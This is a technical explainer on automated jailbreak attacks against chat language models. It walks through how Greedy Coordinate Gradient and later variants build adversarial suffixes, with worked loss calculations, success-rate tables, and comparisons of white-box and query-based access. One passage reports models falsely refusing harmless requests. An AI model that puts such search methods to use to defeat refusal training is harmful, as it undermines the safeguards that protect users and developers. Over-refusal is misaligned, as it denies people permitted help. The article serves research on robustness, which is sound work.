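# Greedy token-substitution jailbreaks of language models, compared with query-based black-box attacks

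## Refusal training, adversarial prompts and levels of access

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, often by inventing a role for the model to play. A program creates a greedy token-substitution jailbreak by adding filler after the request and changing it one token (a short piece of text) at a time, keeping whichever change makes a compliant reply most likely. The best-known such program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023 and needs access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

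Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private. An attacker targeting these models can build an adversarial string on another model and hope it works on the target too, or can send prompts to the target and use the responses to guide the search. Comparing the two approaches requires knowing how a model computes a reply, what refusal training changes, and how much of the computation an outsider can see.

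### From tokens to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, treats the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate a reply, software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) makes the reply repeatable.

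The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. For a prompt x and a three-token reply:

p(y₁y₂y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

If a model gives the tokens of "Paris is lovely" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the whole string has a probability of 0.36.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is calculated from the same numbers, as the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, while a jumble of fragments at 0.0001 each has a perplexity of 10,000. A search that optimizes only for the model's response does not favor readable text, so the strings it produces tend to have high perplexity.

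In a chat product, software puts the developer's instructions before the user's words and a marker that opens the assistant's turn after them. The attacker cannot edit that marker. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out that this makes attacks much harder than in earlier experiments, where the adversarial tokens could come directly before the model's output.

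### How models learn to refuse

A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then fine-tune it, starting with a supervised stage in which they collect prompts paired with the replies they want and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. Some of the pairs match a harmful request with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusals in about 5% of the training pairs are often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. A reinforcement-learning stage usually follows, in which the model writes its own replies and training favours those that human raters or a grading model score highly.

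Refusal training makes the tokens that open a refusal very likely after a harmful request, and those that open a compliant answer very unlikely. The probability of a compliant opening does not fall to zero, however, and other text in the prompt can raise it again.

Refusal also depends heavily on wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the one that read like a dry engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly more explicit about its purpose. Models also refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a question about where to shoot a good photo, which resembles a question about shooting someone. They trace such false refusals partly to the boilerplate refusal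 sentences in training data. When they trained models only on the reasons for refusing, false refusals fell and safety stayed at a comparable level.

With GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training the model to either refuse or comply. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe reply scores zero however useful it is, and a refusal that offers a sensible alternative can still score well. In a controlled comparison, the new training made replies to ambiguous, dual-use prompts safer and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. The roughly 9,000 test prompts came from ChatGPT traffic, so the result is better evidence about requests written by people than about strings that a program has optimised against the model.

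Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, examined the internals of three open models after three kinds of refusal training. No method spread refusal across many components while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal easy to correct with small edits. They caution against treating any of these methods as a complete defence.

### What an attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. Most of the automated jailbreaks discussed here use an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens chosen by a search and added after an unchanged request. A universal suffix is meant to work on many different requests. The search usually aims at a target string, the words the attacker wants the model to produce or to begin its reply with. The information available from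 each attempt depends on the attacker's access to the model.

White-box access means having the model's weights, which anyone can download if the developer has released them. An attacker with the weights can run the model forward to get the exact probability of the target string, then run a backward pass to get the gradient, which estimates how each single-token swap in the suffix would change that probability. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, one backward pass gives rough estimates for all 640,000 swaps.

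Score access is much narrower. The provider runs the model and returns some numbers along with the text, usually log probabilities for the most likely tokens; *TASO* (2025) gives the limit on OpenAI's API as 20 tokens. Each query shows how well one prompt did, so the attacker has to send another to find out whether a swap would do better. A provider can also restrict this access. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues report in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) that OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for tokens in the prompt around September 2023 and restricted a workaround in March 2024. It was still possible to recover these log probabilities that May, at a considerably higher price.

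With text-only access, the attacker sees only the reply. If one prompt gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.1% and another raises it to 2%, both produce a refusal under greedy decoding, quite possibly with identical wording. The attacker cannot tell that the second prompt makes the compliant opening twenty times more likely. With score access, the attacker could see the difference if the compliant token was likely enough to be among those the provider reports. White-box access would always reveal the difference and would also help the attacker choose which token to change next.

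Published work uses "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) both call an attacker with log probabilities "gray-box", while *TASO* counts the same attacker as black-box. NIST's examples of grey-box knowledge include knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters, which is a different kind of access. *SoK* (2026), a later survey, lets its black-box attackers use surrogate models as well. A success rate labelled "black-box" may therefore come from an attack that used log probabilities, replies alone, or a surrogate model.

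### Transfer attacks and query-based attacks

A transfer attack builds its prompt on one model and replays it on another. It may need only one query to the target, but if that query fails, the attacker learns little about how to fix the prompt. A query-based attack uses the target's responses to choose the next attempt, so it can correct itself, though each correction requires more queries.

Researchers faced the same trade-off earlier with image classifiers, which mislabel a picture after small, chosen changes to its pixels. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) judged the success rates of transfer attacks unsatisfactory, because nothing corrects the attack when the substitute model's gradient points the wrong way for the target. Query-based attacks succeeded more often but needed enormous numbers of queries. Estimating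 a gradient one input value at a time takes a number of queries proportional to the number of values in the image, which is about 270,000 for a standard ImageNet picture. Cheng and colleagues used the substitute's gradient to choose which changes to try on the target, and succeeded more often with far fewer queries. The gap between transfer and query-based attacks was widest for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. Hayase and colleagues note that transfer attacks rarely achieve this, while query-based attacks can succeed nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet classifiers with a few thousand queries.

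Language-model attacks have adopted the combination of a proxy model and queries to the target. The proxy is a local model whose gradients or losses are used in place of the target's. A query-based attack can use it to discard poor candidates before querying the target with the rest.

### Why text was harder to attack than images

An attacker can change an image's pixels very slightly, and the gradient predicts the effect of such small changes well, so the attacker can use it to reduce the loss in many small steps. Gradients are a less reliable guide to token substitutions, because they describe only what happens close to the starting point and there are no intermediate tokens between, say, "cat" and "dog". Testing every possible suffix is also infeasible, since a 20-token suffix over a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible values.

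The search methods available in mid-2023 worked poorly against models with alignment training. Carlini and colleagues tested two of them, ARCA, which improves a prompt one position at a time, and GBDA, which replaces the choice of token with a continuous approximation that can be optimized with gradients. Each could change up to 30 tokens to try to make a model emit one to three tokens of toxic text. When the adversarial tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no chat or safety training, 61% on a version of LLaMA without explicit alignment, and 8% on Vicuna, which had been through alignment fine-tuning. GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time on the same three models.

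To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were poor, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They took snippets of text, placed a very large number of short token sequences in front of each by brute force, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. For example, GPT-2 nearly always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but it may produce a closing bracket instead if the preceding text has opened a bracket around a first name. They used rare outputs like this as targets, because the brute-force run had already found at least one token sequence that produced each of them. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to vary, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

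These cases ran only on GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of compute, and their targets were not toxic. They are good evidence that the searches were weak, but no evidence that Vicuna was vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues argued for that indirectly, using open models that also accept images. Adversarial images made all of these models produce toxic text in 100% of trials. An image reaches the language model as continuous vectors, so some inputs clearly did defeat the models' training. It was still a conjecture that a sequence of actual tokens could do the same, which GCG strongly supported later that year.

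### Two tasks and a success rate

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark they wrote for the purpose. In its Harmful Strings part, the attacker must make the model output an exact string, 16 tokens long on average and 44 at most. The Harmful Behaviors part consists of instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, whatever the wording. Zou and colleagues describe 500 items in each part, but the set of strings that Hayase and colleagues later used has 574.

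Eliciting an exact string ought to be harder than eliciting compliance with a harmful request, because many different replies count as compliance. Carlini and colleagues had also noticed that a model which begins a harmful reply tends to continue it on its own, but this tendency doesn't help produce an exact string. Even if the model gives every token of a 16-token target a probability of 0.9, the complete string has a probability of only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. Under greedy decoding, each of the 16 tokens has to be the model's most probable token at its position.

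The white-box results support this only in part. GCG produced 88% of the strings it tried and 99% of the behaviours on Vicuna-7B, but 57% and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A difference in set-up may explain the Llama-2 figures. For strings, the search controlled the whole user message, while for behaviours it had to overcome a harmful request already in the prompt. Exact strings look far harder to produce without the target's weights. Hayase and colleagues took prompts that GCG had built on one open model, replayed them on another and got none of the strings in any of the pairings they tested. They also adapted AutoDAN, an effective method for ordinary jailbreaks, to produce exact strings. It produced one string out of 574 in one mode and none in the other.

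These percentages are all attack success rates, meaning the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds under a stated criterion and budget. A rate means little without both. Researchers still dispute how to judge compliance, and the budget can matter as much as the criterion. Zou and colleagues ran the GPT and Claude models at settings meant to give one repeatable reply, but for PaLM-2, a Google model, they sampled eight replies and counted a success if any of them complied. If each independent reply has a 10% chance of complying, sampling eight raises the success rate to 57% with no change to the prompt or the model.

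## One step of the search: the loss, the gradient shortlist and the best swap

GCG starts with a suffix of arbitrary tokens and repeats one step several hundred times to improve it. In each step, it uses the gradient to list promising single-token swaps, tests a random sample of them on the model, and keeps the swap that makes the target string most likely. To compare suffixes, the search needs a numerical measure of how close each one is to producing the target.

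### The adversarial loss

That number is the adversarial loss, the negative log probability that the model gives the target string. For a prompt x and a target with tokens y₁ to y_H, it is a sum with one term per target token:

L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_H | x, y₁ … y_{H−1})

The prompt x includes the request, the suffix and the text the chat software adds, but the search can change only the suffix. A lower loss is better for the attacker, and a loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target.

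Suppose the target is "Roses are red" and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the whole string has a probability of 0.09. The negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of 2.41. A swap that raised the probability of "Roses" to 0.4 and left the others alone would double the probability of the string and reduce the loss to 1.71. Making "red" certain would reduce the loss by only 0.11. Most of the possible improvement is in the first token.

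Software appends the target to the prompt and runs the model forward once to get the probability of each target token given the tokens before it, so the model doesn't have to write a reply during this step. The loss can therefore fall while the visible reply stays the same.

A total loss below 0.69 guarantees that greedy decoding produces the exact target string. The string then has a probability above one half, so every token in it does too, and no other token can be more probable at any position. Greedy decoding can also produce the string when the loss is much higher. For example, sixteen target tokens could each have a probability of 0.4 and still be the model's top choice at their positions, with a total loss of 14.7.

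Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss of the first, second, fourth and eighth target tokens during GCG runs and found that the first was the main source of difficulty. This makes sense for a model trained to refuse, because it computes the probabilities of later tokens with the compliant opening already in place. The formula gives every target token equal weight, and Liu and colleagues argue that the easier tokens add noise to the search for the hard one. Some later versions of GCG change the objective for this reason.

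### Why the target is only an opening

If an attacker wants a poem about the sea from a model trained to refuse to recite poetry, using a complete poem as the target string has several drawbacks. Many other poems would do just as well, some of them more probable under the model, but the loss would measure only the probability of the chosen one. The attacker would also need to have the poem already. Zou and colleagues add that a full answer fits only one request, so it can't serve as the target for a universal suffix.

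GCG aims instead at an affirmative opening, such as "Here is a poem about the sea". This relies on Carlini and colleagues' observation that a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on. The target ends after the opening, so the model can continue in whatever way is most probable.

The target opening repeats the request to make it harder for a suffix to lower the loss by changing the subject. Earlier attacks on models that accept images had often succeeded by targeting only the first token of the reply. Zou and colleagues point out that in text, a suffix could make "Sure" more likely by cancelling the request for a poem and asking for the name of a colour instead. The loss would then be low even though the model would not write the poem.

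Asking a model to open with an affirmative phrase is much less effective than searching for tokens that make it do so. Zou and colleagues added such an instruction to 388 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4, and stayed at zero on two Claude models and PaLM-2.

The loss is only a proxy for what the attacker wants, because a model can produce the whole target opening and then refuse or write something useless. Zou and colleagues therefore judged success on harmful requests by the reply. They reported the loss as a secondary measure for exact strings, where producing the target is the attacker's goal.

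### From the gradient to a kept swap

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to numbers, so the search first needs to represent the token at each position as numbers. It uses a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking up a row in a table. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that the one-hot form helps because looking up a row has no gradient, while multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same row and does have one. A backward pass can then carry the gradient through the model and the embedding table to every entry of the one-hot vector.

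Write g for the gradient at one position, a for the token now there and v for a possible replacement. The estimated effect of the swap is:

L(after the swap) − L(now) ≈ g_v − g_a

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) write the predicted change in loss equivalently as the difference between the two tokens' embeddings multiplied by the gradient with respect to the embedding. At a given position, the current token's gradient entry, g_a, is the same for every replacement, so the tokens with the most negative gradient entries have the lowest predicted losses.

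One GCG step then runs as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current prompt to get the gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradient.
3. Make a batch of B candidates. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on every candidate to get its exact loss.
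5. Replace the current suffix with the candidate that has the lowest loss.

The next step needs a new gradient, because changing one token alters the effect of changing any of the others.

The gradient determines which swaps are eligible for testing, but the algorithm chooses among the tested swaps by their exact loss. A swap with a poor predicted loss is therefore chosen if its exact loss is the lowest in the batch. The algorithm as Zou and colleagues print it also doesn't compare the candidates with the current suffix. The best candidate replaces the current suffix even if every candidate is worse, so the loss can go up from one step to the next.

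### Why the prediction is often wrong

A swap can be pictured as a gradual blend from one token's one-hot vector to another's. Partway from "fog" to "sun", for example, the input is 70% of the "fog" embedding plus 30% of the "sun" embedding, which no text can produce. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the start of this path, and the estimate extends that slope in a straight line to the end. If the loss is now 3.0 and the initial slope is −0.9, the predicted loss after the swap is 2.1. But the true loss might fall for the first third of the path, then rise to 3.2 by the end.

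The gradient only estimates the effect of swapping a token, and the estimate should be better for tokens close to the current one. GCG compensates for the error by testing large batches of swaps. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a gradient-based method for finding tokens that models mishandle, instead limits its search to nearby tokens.

Cardoso and colleagues tested how good the estimate is on a harmless task, using GCG to look for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. At points along earlier GCG runs for 50 features, they drew 64 new swaps from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens and checked which improved the result. A token near the top of the shortlist was not much more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the largest improvements clustered near the top.

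They drew another 64 swaps from tokens to which the model assigned high probability in context, ignoring the gradient. Many of these improved the result despite middling or poor gradient ranks. The helpful swaps that the gradient ranked worst were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. When they sampled replacements evenly from the whole vocabulary, more improvements came from the better-ranked tokens, so the gradient is informative, but only as a coarse filter. The objective was the activation of an internal feature rather than the probability of a target string, so the size of the gradient's error may well differ for jailbreaks.

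Ciosek and colleagues tested how precise the gradient in a jailbreak search needs to be. They removed GCG's backward pass and predicted the gradient from the model's internal activations with a linear regression, but still used the exact loss to choose among candidates. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ordinary GCG succeeded on 49.4% of requests against Qwen2.5-3B, and the version with predicted gradients succeeded on 50.9%. On Llama-2-7B the figures were 17.2% and 19.4%. Random suffixes with no search succeeded 5.9% and 8.1% of the time, so the searches' choice of tokens mattered. An approximate gradient was enough to put useful swaps on the shortlist, at least in these short runs of 25 steps.

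### A two-token example

In an example with invented numbers, the vocabulary has five tokens (sun, sea, fog, oak and tin) and the suffix has two positions. The suffix is currently "fog tin", with a loss of 3.0. Each position has four possible replacements, so there are eight possible swaps. GCG shortlists two swaps per position and, in this small case, tests all four shortlisted swaps.

| Suffix after the swap | Position changed | Predicted loss | True loss | Tested |
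|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun tin | 1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | yes |
| fog sea | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | yes |
| oak tin | 1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | yes, kept |
| fog sun | 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | yes |
| sea tin | 1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | no |
| fog fog | 2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | no |
| tin tin | 1 | 3.3 | 1.9 | no |
| fog oak | 2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | no |

A search that used the gradient alone would choose "sun tin" and increase the loss. GCG avoids this by running the model on the four candidates, and keeps "oak tin", which has a loss of 2.4. It never tests "tin tin", which has the lowest true loss of all, because the gradient predicts that this swap would increase the loss.

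The search may still find the swap it missed. "Tin tin" is one change away from "oak tin", and the new gradient, computed from a different starting point, might rank that swap higher. If it doesn't, the search will keep missing the swap no matter how many steps it runs.

Suppose the search reaches "tin tin", which has a loss of 1.9. Changing the first token gives either the original "fog tin", at 3.0, or one of three suffixes from the table, with losses between 2.4 and 3.2. Suppose that changing the second token also gives higher losses, the lowest being 2.2 for "tin sea". Every single-token swap then raises the loss, so "tin tin" is a local minimum. "Sea sun" might have a loss of only 0.8, but reaching it one swap at a time means passing through either "sea tin", at 3.1, or "tin sun", at, say, 2.7.

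A search that accepted only improvements would stop here. GCG as published moves to the best candidate in its batch, even if it is no improvement. That candidate might be "tin sea", and the best swap from there may lead back to "tin tin". GCG can cycle like this for many steps. Because it chooses candidates at random, a batch sometimes omits the swap that leads back, and the search may then move somewhere new.

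Chance also strongly affects a run's result. In a separate experiment on 50 features, weighted towards difficult ones, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same start was 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the strongest activation that ordinary text produced. Starting from a prompt the model had written itself gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. An attack that fails on one run may succeed on another with the same settings, so a single failure is weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

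### The number of evaluations

Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, a batch of 512 and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, the shortlists reduce the 640,000 possible swaps to 5,120. Each batch contains about 487 different swaps on average, because random draws sometimes repeat.

Each step therefore tests less than 0.1% of the possible swaps. A good swap on the shortlist has slightly less than a 10% chance of being tested in any one step, and about a 63% chance of being tested at least once if it stays there for ten steps. Unlike the two-token example, the full-size search can miss the best swap even when the gradient ranks it highly, because the random draw can leave it out.

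A full run takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 loss evaluations and 500 backward passes. Testing every swap at every step would take 320 million evaluations. Zou and colleagues describe the forward evaluations as by far the largest part of the computation. But Ciosek and colleagues produced suffixes 1.5 to 3 times faster by removing the backward pass, so its share of the computation evidently depends on the set-up.

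An attacker who runs the model can evaluate many candidates at once on graphics processors. If the attacker had to send each candidate to a company's API instead, the same search would take 256,000 queries and require a substitute for the gradient.

These figures are for one request and one model. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix against several requests or models by summing the losses, and each added request or model requires proportionally more evaluations.

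### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

The gradient estimate used to make the shortlist predates chat models. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used it to attack a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. Their attack sought to maximize the classifier's loss on the correct topic, while GCG minimizes the loss on a target string, but the calculation is the same. One forward and one backward pass estimated how every possible character change would affect the loss, whereas an exact search would have had to run the classifier once for each change.

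HotFlip chose its changes from these estimates, without testing a list of alternatives exactly. It partly offset the risk of a wrong estimate with a beam search, which works on several partly altered texts at once (ten in this case). The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes the classifier made with at least 90% confidence. A greedy search, which follows a single text, did less well.

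Replacing whole words was much harder because the new sentence had to keep its meaning for the test to be fair. Under strict rules about similarity and grammar, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 reviews where one or two word swaps changed a film-review classifier's prediction, about 2% of those it had classified correctly. A jailbreak suffix has no such restriction, so any token can go in any position.

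In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added tokens to a text instead of editing it. They searched for short sequences, called triggers, that would cause a chosen error when attached to any input in a dataset. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one trigger cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does follow.

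*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a variant of this search to find out what language models had learned in pretraining. The researchers put a film review in a template, followed by several trigger tokens and a blank, then searched for triggers that made the model fill the blank with a word matching the review's sentiment. RoBERTa, an early language model, reached 91.4% accuracy with the best automatic prompt and 85.2% with a prompt the researchers had written by hand.

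AutoPrompt already contains most of a GCG step. It picks one trigger position, uses the gradient to shortlist the k most promising tokens for it, runs the model with each one and keeps the best. Shin and colleagues used shortlists of 10 or 100 tokens. Testing several tokens protects the search from a single bad prediction, which HotFlip could not do. It also takes more computation, and Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) criticise AutoPrompt in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* for the number of extra forward passes it needs.

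Gradients with respect to embeddings and gradients with respect to one-hot vectors rank the replacement tokens identically, because a token's entry in the one-hot gradient is the dot product of its embedding and the embedding gradient. The equations therefore don't support *GlitchMiner*'s claim that AutoPrompt makes more accurate predictions because it uses embedding gradients.

The main difference between AutoPrompt and GCG is that AutoPrompt picks a position before looking for the best token to put there, while GCG shortlists tokens for every position and compares candidates from all of them in the same batch. In the two-token example, an AutoPrompt step that had picked the second position would test "fog sea" and "fog sun" and finish with a loss of 2.6, even though a swap at the first position reaches 2.4. A suffix often has positions where no available swap helps much, and a search that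 picks its position first will use whole steps on them.

### Two continuous alternatives

GBDA and PEZ, the other two methods that Zou and colleagues compared with GCG, adjust continuous numbers in small steps, as an attacker would with an image, and convert the result into tokens. This delays the choice between discrete swaps for as long as possible.

GBDA comes from Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the search adjusts these probabilities. To get a gradient, GBDA feeds the model a weighted average of token embeddings, with weights from a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

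weight of token j = exp((θ_j + n_j) / T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + n_v) / T)

Here θ_j is the adjustable score of token j, n_j is random noise and T is a temperature. When T is high, the weights are spread over many tokens. As T approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to one token, and the average is close to that token's embedding. When the optimisation ends, GBDA samples actual tokens from the learned probabilities.

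The model can respond quite differently to a blend of "sea" and "fog" than to either word. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some sampled texts may fail even when the optimisation has succeeded, so they keep sampling until one works. This was good enough for attacking classifiers. On a news-topic task, GBDA cut the accuracy of BERT, another early language model, from about 95% to 2.5%, while keeping the text reasonably fluent and close in meaning to the original.

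PEZ, which Wen and colleagues designed mainly for writing image-generation prompts, keeps one adjustable vector per position. Before each run of the model, it rounds every vector to the nearest real token embedding. It then computes the gradient at the rounded vectors and uses it to update the unrounded ones.

A one-dimensional example shows why PEZ keeps both the adjustable value and the rounded one. Suppose there are two tokens, at 0 and 1, and the adjustable value starts at 0.2 and increases by 0.1 with each update. The model receives the token at 0 until the fourth update brings the value to 0.6, which is closer to the token at 1. A method that replaced the value with the rounded one after every update would return to 0 each time. Wen and colleagues describe this kind of stagnation in earlier methods. But PEZ changes tokens whenever the accumulated updates cross a boundary, without first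 checking that the new token lowers the loss, whereas GCG tests its swaps before choosing one.

### The white-box results of 2023

Zou and colleagues ran all four methods on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open chat models with about seven billion parameters each. Every method could change 20 tokens and had 500 steps. The table gives success rates in per cent. The columns for strings and single requests cover 100 cases each, and every case had its own search. For the columns headed "new requests", they used each method to optimise one suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tested that suffix on 100 others.

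| Method | Vicuna: exact strings | Vicuna: single requests | Vicuna: new requests | Llama-2: exact strings | Llama-2: single requests | Llama-2: new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 98 | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 98 | 57 | 56 | 84 |

The methods differ most in how often they make the model output an exact target string. AutoPrompt, the next best method after GCG, succeeded on 25% of strings on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2, while GBDA and PEZ produced none on either model. The final losses follow the same order. On Vicuna they were 0.1 for GCG, 0.5 for AutoPrompt, 2.3 for PEZ and 2.9 for GBDA. If these are averages per token, as is usual, GCG gave a typical target token a probability of about 90%, AutoPrompt about 61%, and the two continuous methods 10% or less.

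AutoPrompt and GCG had the same batch size and shortlist length, so they made the same number of loss evaluations. This makes their comparison the best evidence that searching all positions helps. However, AutoPrompt's shortlist for one position contains only 256 tokens, so at least half of its batch of 512 must be duplicates, while GCG draws from 5,120 swaps and rarely repeats one. Some of GCG's advantage could come from testing more distinct candidates at each step, which it can do because it searches every position.

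The comparison with GBDA and PEZ is less even. Zou and colleagues gave each method 16 starting points and 500 steps, for a total of 8,000 evaluations, each with a backward pass. GCG had 256,000 forward evaluations. Wen and colleagues had used 3,000 steps for PEZ in their image experiments. GBDA and PEZ both scored zero at Zou and colleagues' settings, but this doesn't show how they would have done with a much larger budget. Their losses were so far from GCG's that a modest increase seems unlikely to have closed the gap.

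When the goal was compliance with a request, the choice of search mattered less on Vicuna, the weaker model. AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of single requests there, almost as often as GCG. On Llama-2, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% and GCG on 56%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 requests. The gap on Llama-2 was larger when one suffix had to work on new requests, where GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%.

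In GCG's own results on Llama-2, a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of new ones, but suffixes optimised for individual requests worked only 56% of the time. This is surprising, because a suffix that has to work on only one request should be easier to find. The most likely explanation is that many of the individual searches stalled even though working suffixes existed. The search for the shared suffix also used far more computation, because it had to score each candidate on up to 25 requests. The 56% is therefore the success rate of a single 500-step search per request, and Llama-2's actual vulnerability was probably greater.

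Both models date from 2023, and success on newer ones varies widely. With only 25 steps and 64 tokens per shortlist, Ciosek and colleagues got 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model, but 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, from 2025. On a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on 60 of 100 requests against Qwen2.5-3B and on none against Qwen3-4B. With the shorter search, success against Llama-2-7B on HarmBench was 17.2%, well below its 2023 figure, but the requests and the method of judging replies had also changed. Qwen3-4B may be much harder to attack than the older models, or it may mainly need a longer search.

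## What later versions changed, and how much they gained

Later versions of GCG change what the loss measures, how the search picks its candidates, where in the prompt the tokens go, or how much computation each step takes. Others replace the token swaps with a continuous search. Most report their gains on Llama-2-7B-Chat, because models that are easier to jailbreak leave little room for improvement. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna-7B and 54% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. These tests used 50 requests from AdvBench, as do several later papers, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

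### Objectives that look past the opening

GCG's loss measures only how likely the model is to give the target opening, not what follows it. Suppose the target is again "Here is a poem about the sea" and the attacker has two suffixes, with invented numbers. With the first, the model gives the opening with a probability of 0.9 but then refuses 70% of the time. With the second, the probability is 0.6 and the model then refuses only 5% of the time. If the model writes a poem whenever it gives the opening and doesn't then refuse, the first suffix gets the opening and a poem 27% of the time and the second 57%. GCG would still keep the first, because its loss is lower, 0.11 against 0.51.

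Real attacks also fail this way. Jia and colleagues show a reply that repeats the target verbatim, then refuses in the next sentence. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes replies that comply in form only, such as code with an alarming function name and a harmless body.

Jia and colleagues lengthened the target with a statement that the coming answer is harmful. With at most 1,000 steps per request, this raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 82%. The longer target was harder to reach, and the average run grew from 510 steps to 955. The statement mattered less when combined with the two other changes in their method, I-GCG, where it raised the success rate from 92% to 100%, a difference of four requests.

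Xu and colleagues got only 55% on the same model when they combined this kind of target with ordinary GCG updates. They argue that asking a model to call its own answer harmful conflicts with its safety training and so makes the attack harder. Their method, TAO-Attack, penalises refusal directly:

L(x) = −log p(target | x) + α log p(refusal | x, target)

The refusal in the formula is one the model gave earlier to the same request with a random suffix. The loss falls as this refusal becomes less likely to follow the target opening. With α = 0.2, the value Xu and colleagues used, the two poem suffixes have losses of 0.03 and −0.09, so the search now ranks the second higher. Once the model produces the whole opening, TAO-Attack switches to a loss that penalises the model's current continuation, which pushes the search towards a different one.

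In a test of the separate components, Xu and colleagues replaced the harmfulness statement with the refusal penalty. Success rose from 65% to 100%, and the average number of steps fell from 620 to 261. The second loss cut the steps to 243. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests the test covered only about 20 requests.

A more radical change is to drop the fixed target and score whole replies. Geisler and colleagues (2025) did this with REINFORCE, a standard technique from reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is the average score of the model's replies:

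J(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y)

Here R(y) is the score that a judge model gives reply y. The gradient of J is the average of R(y) ∇ log p(y | x) over replies sampled from the model, so each sampled reply becomes more likely in proportion to its score. This objective would rank the two poem suffixes correctly, because a reply that opens well and then refuses scores zero.

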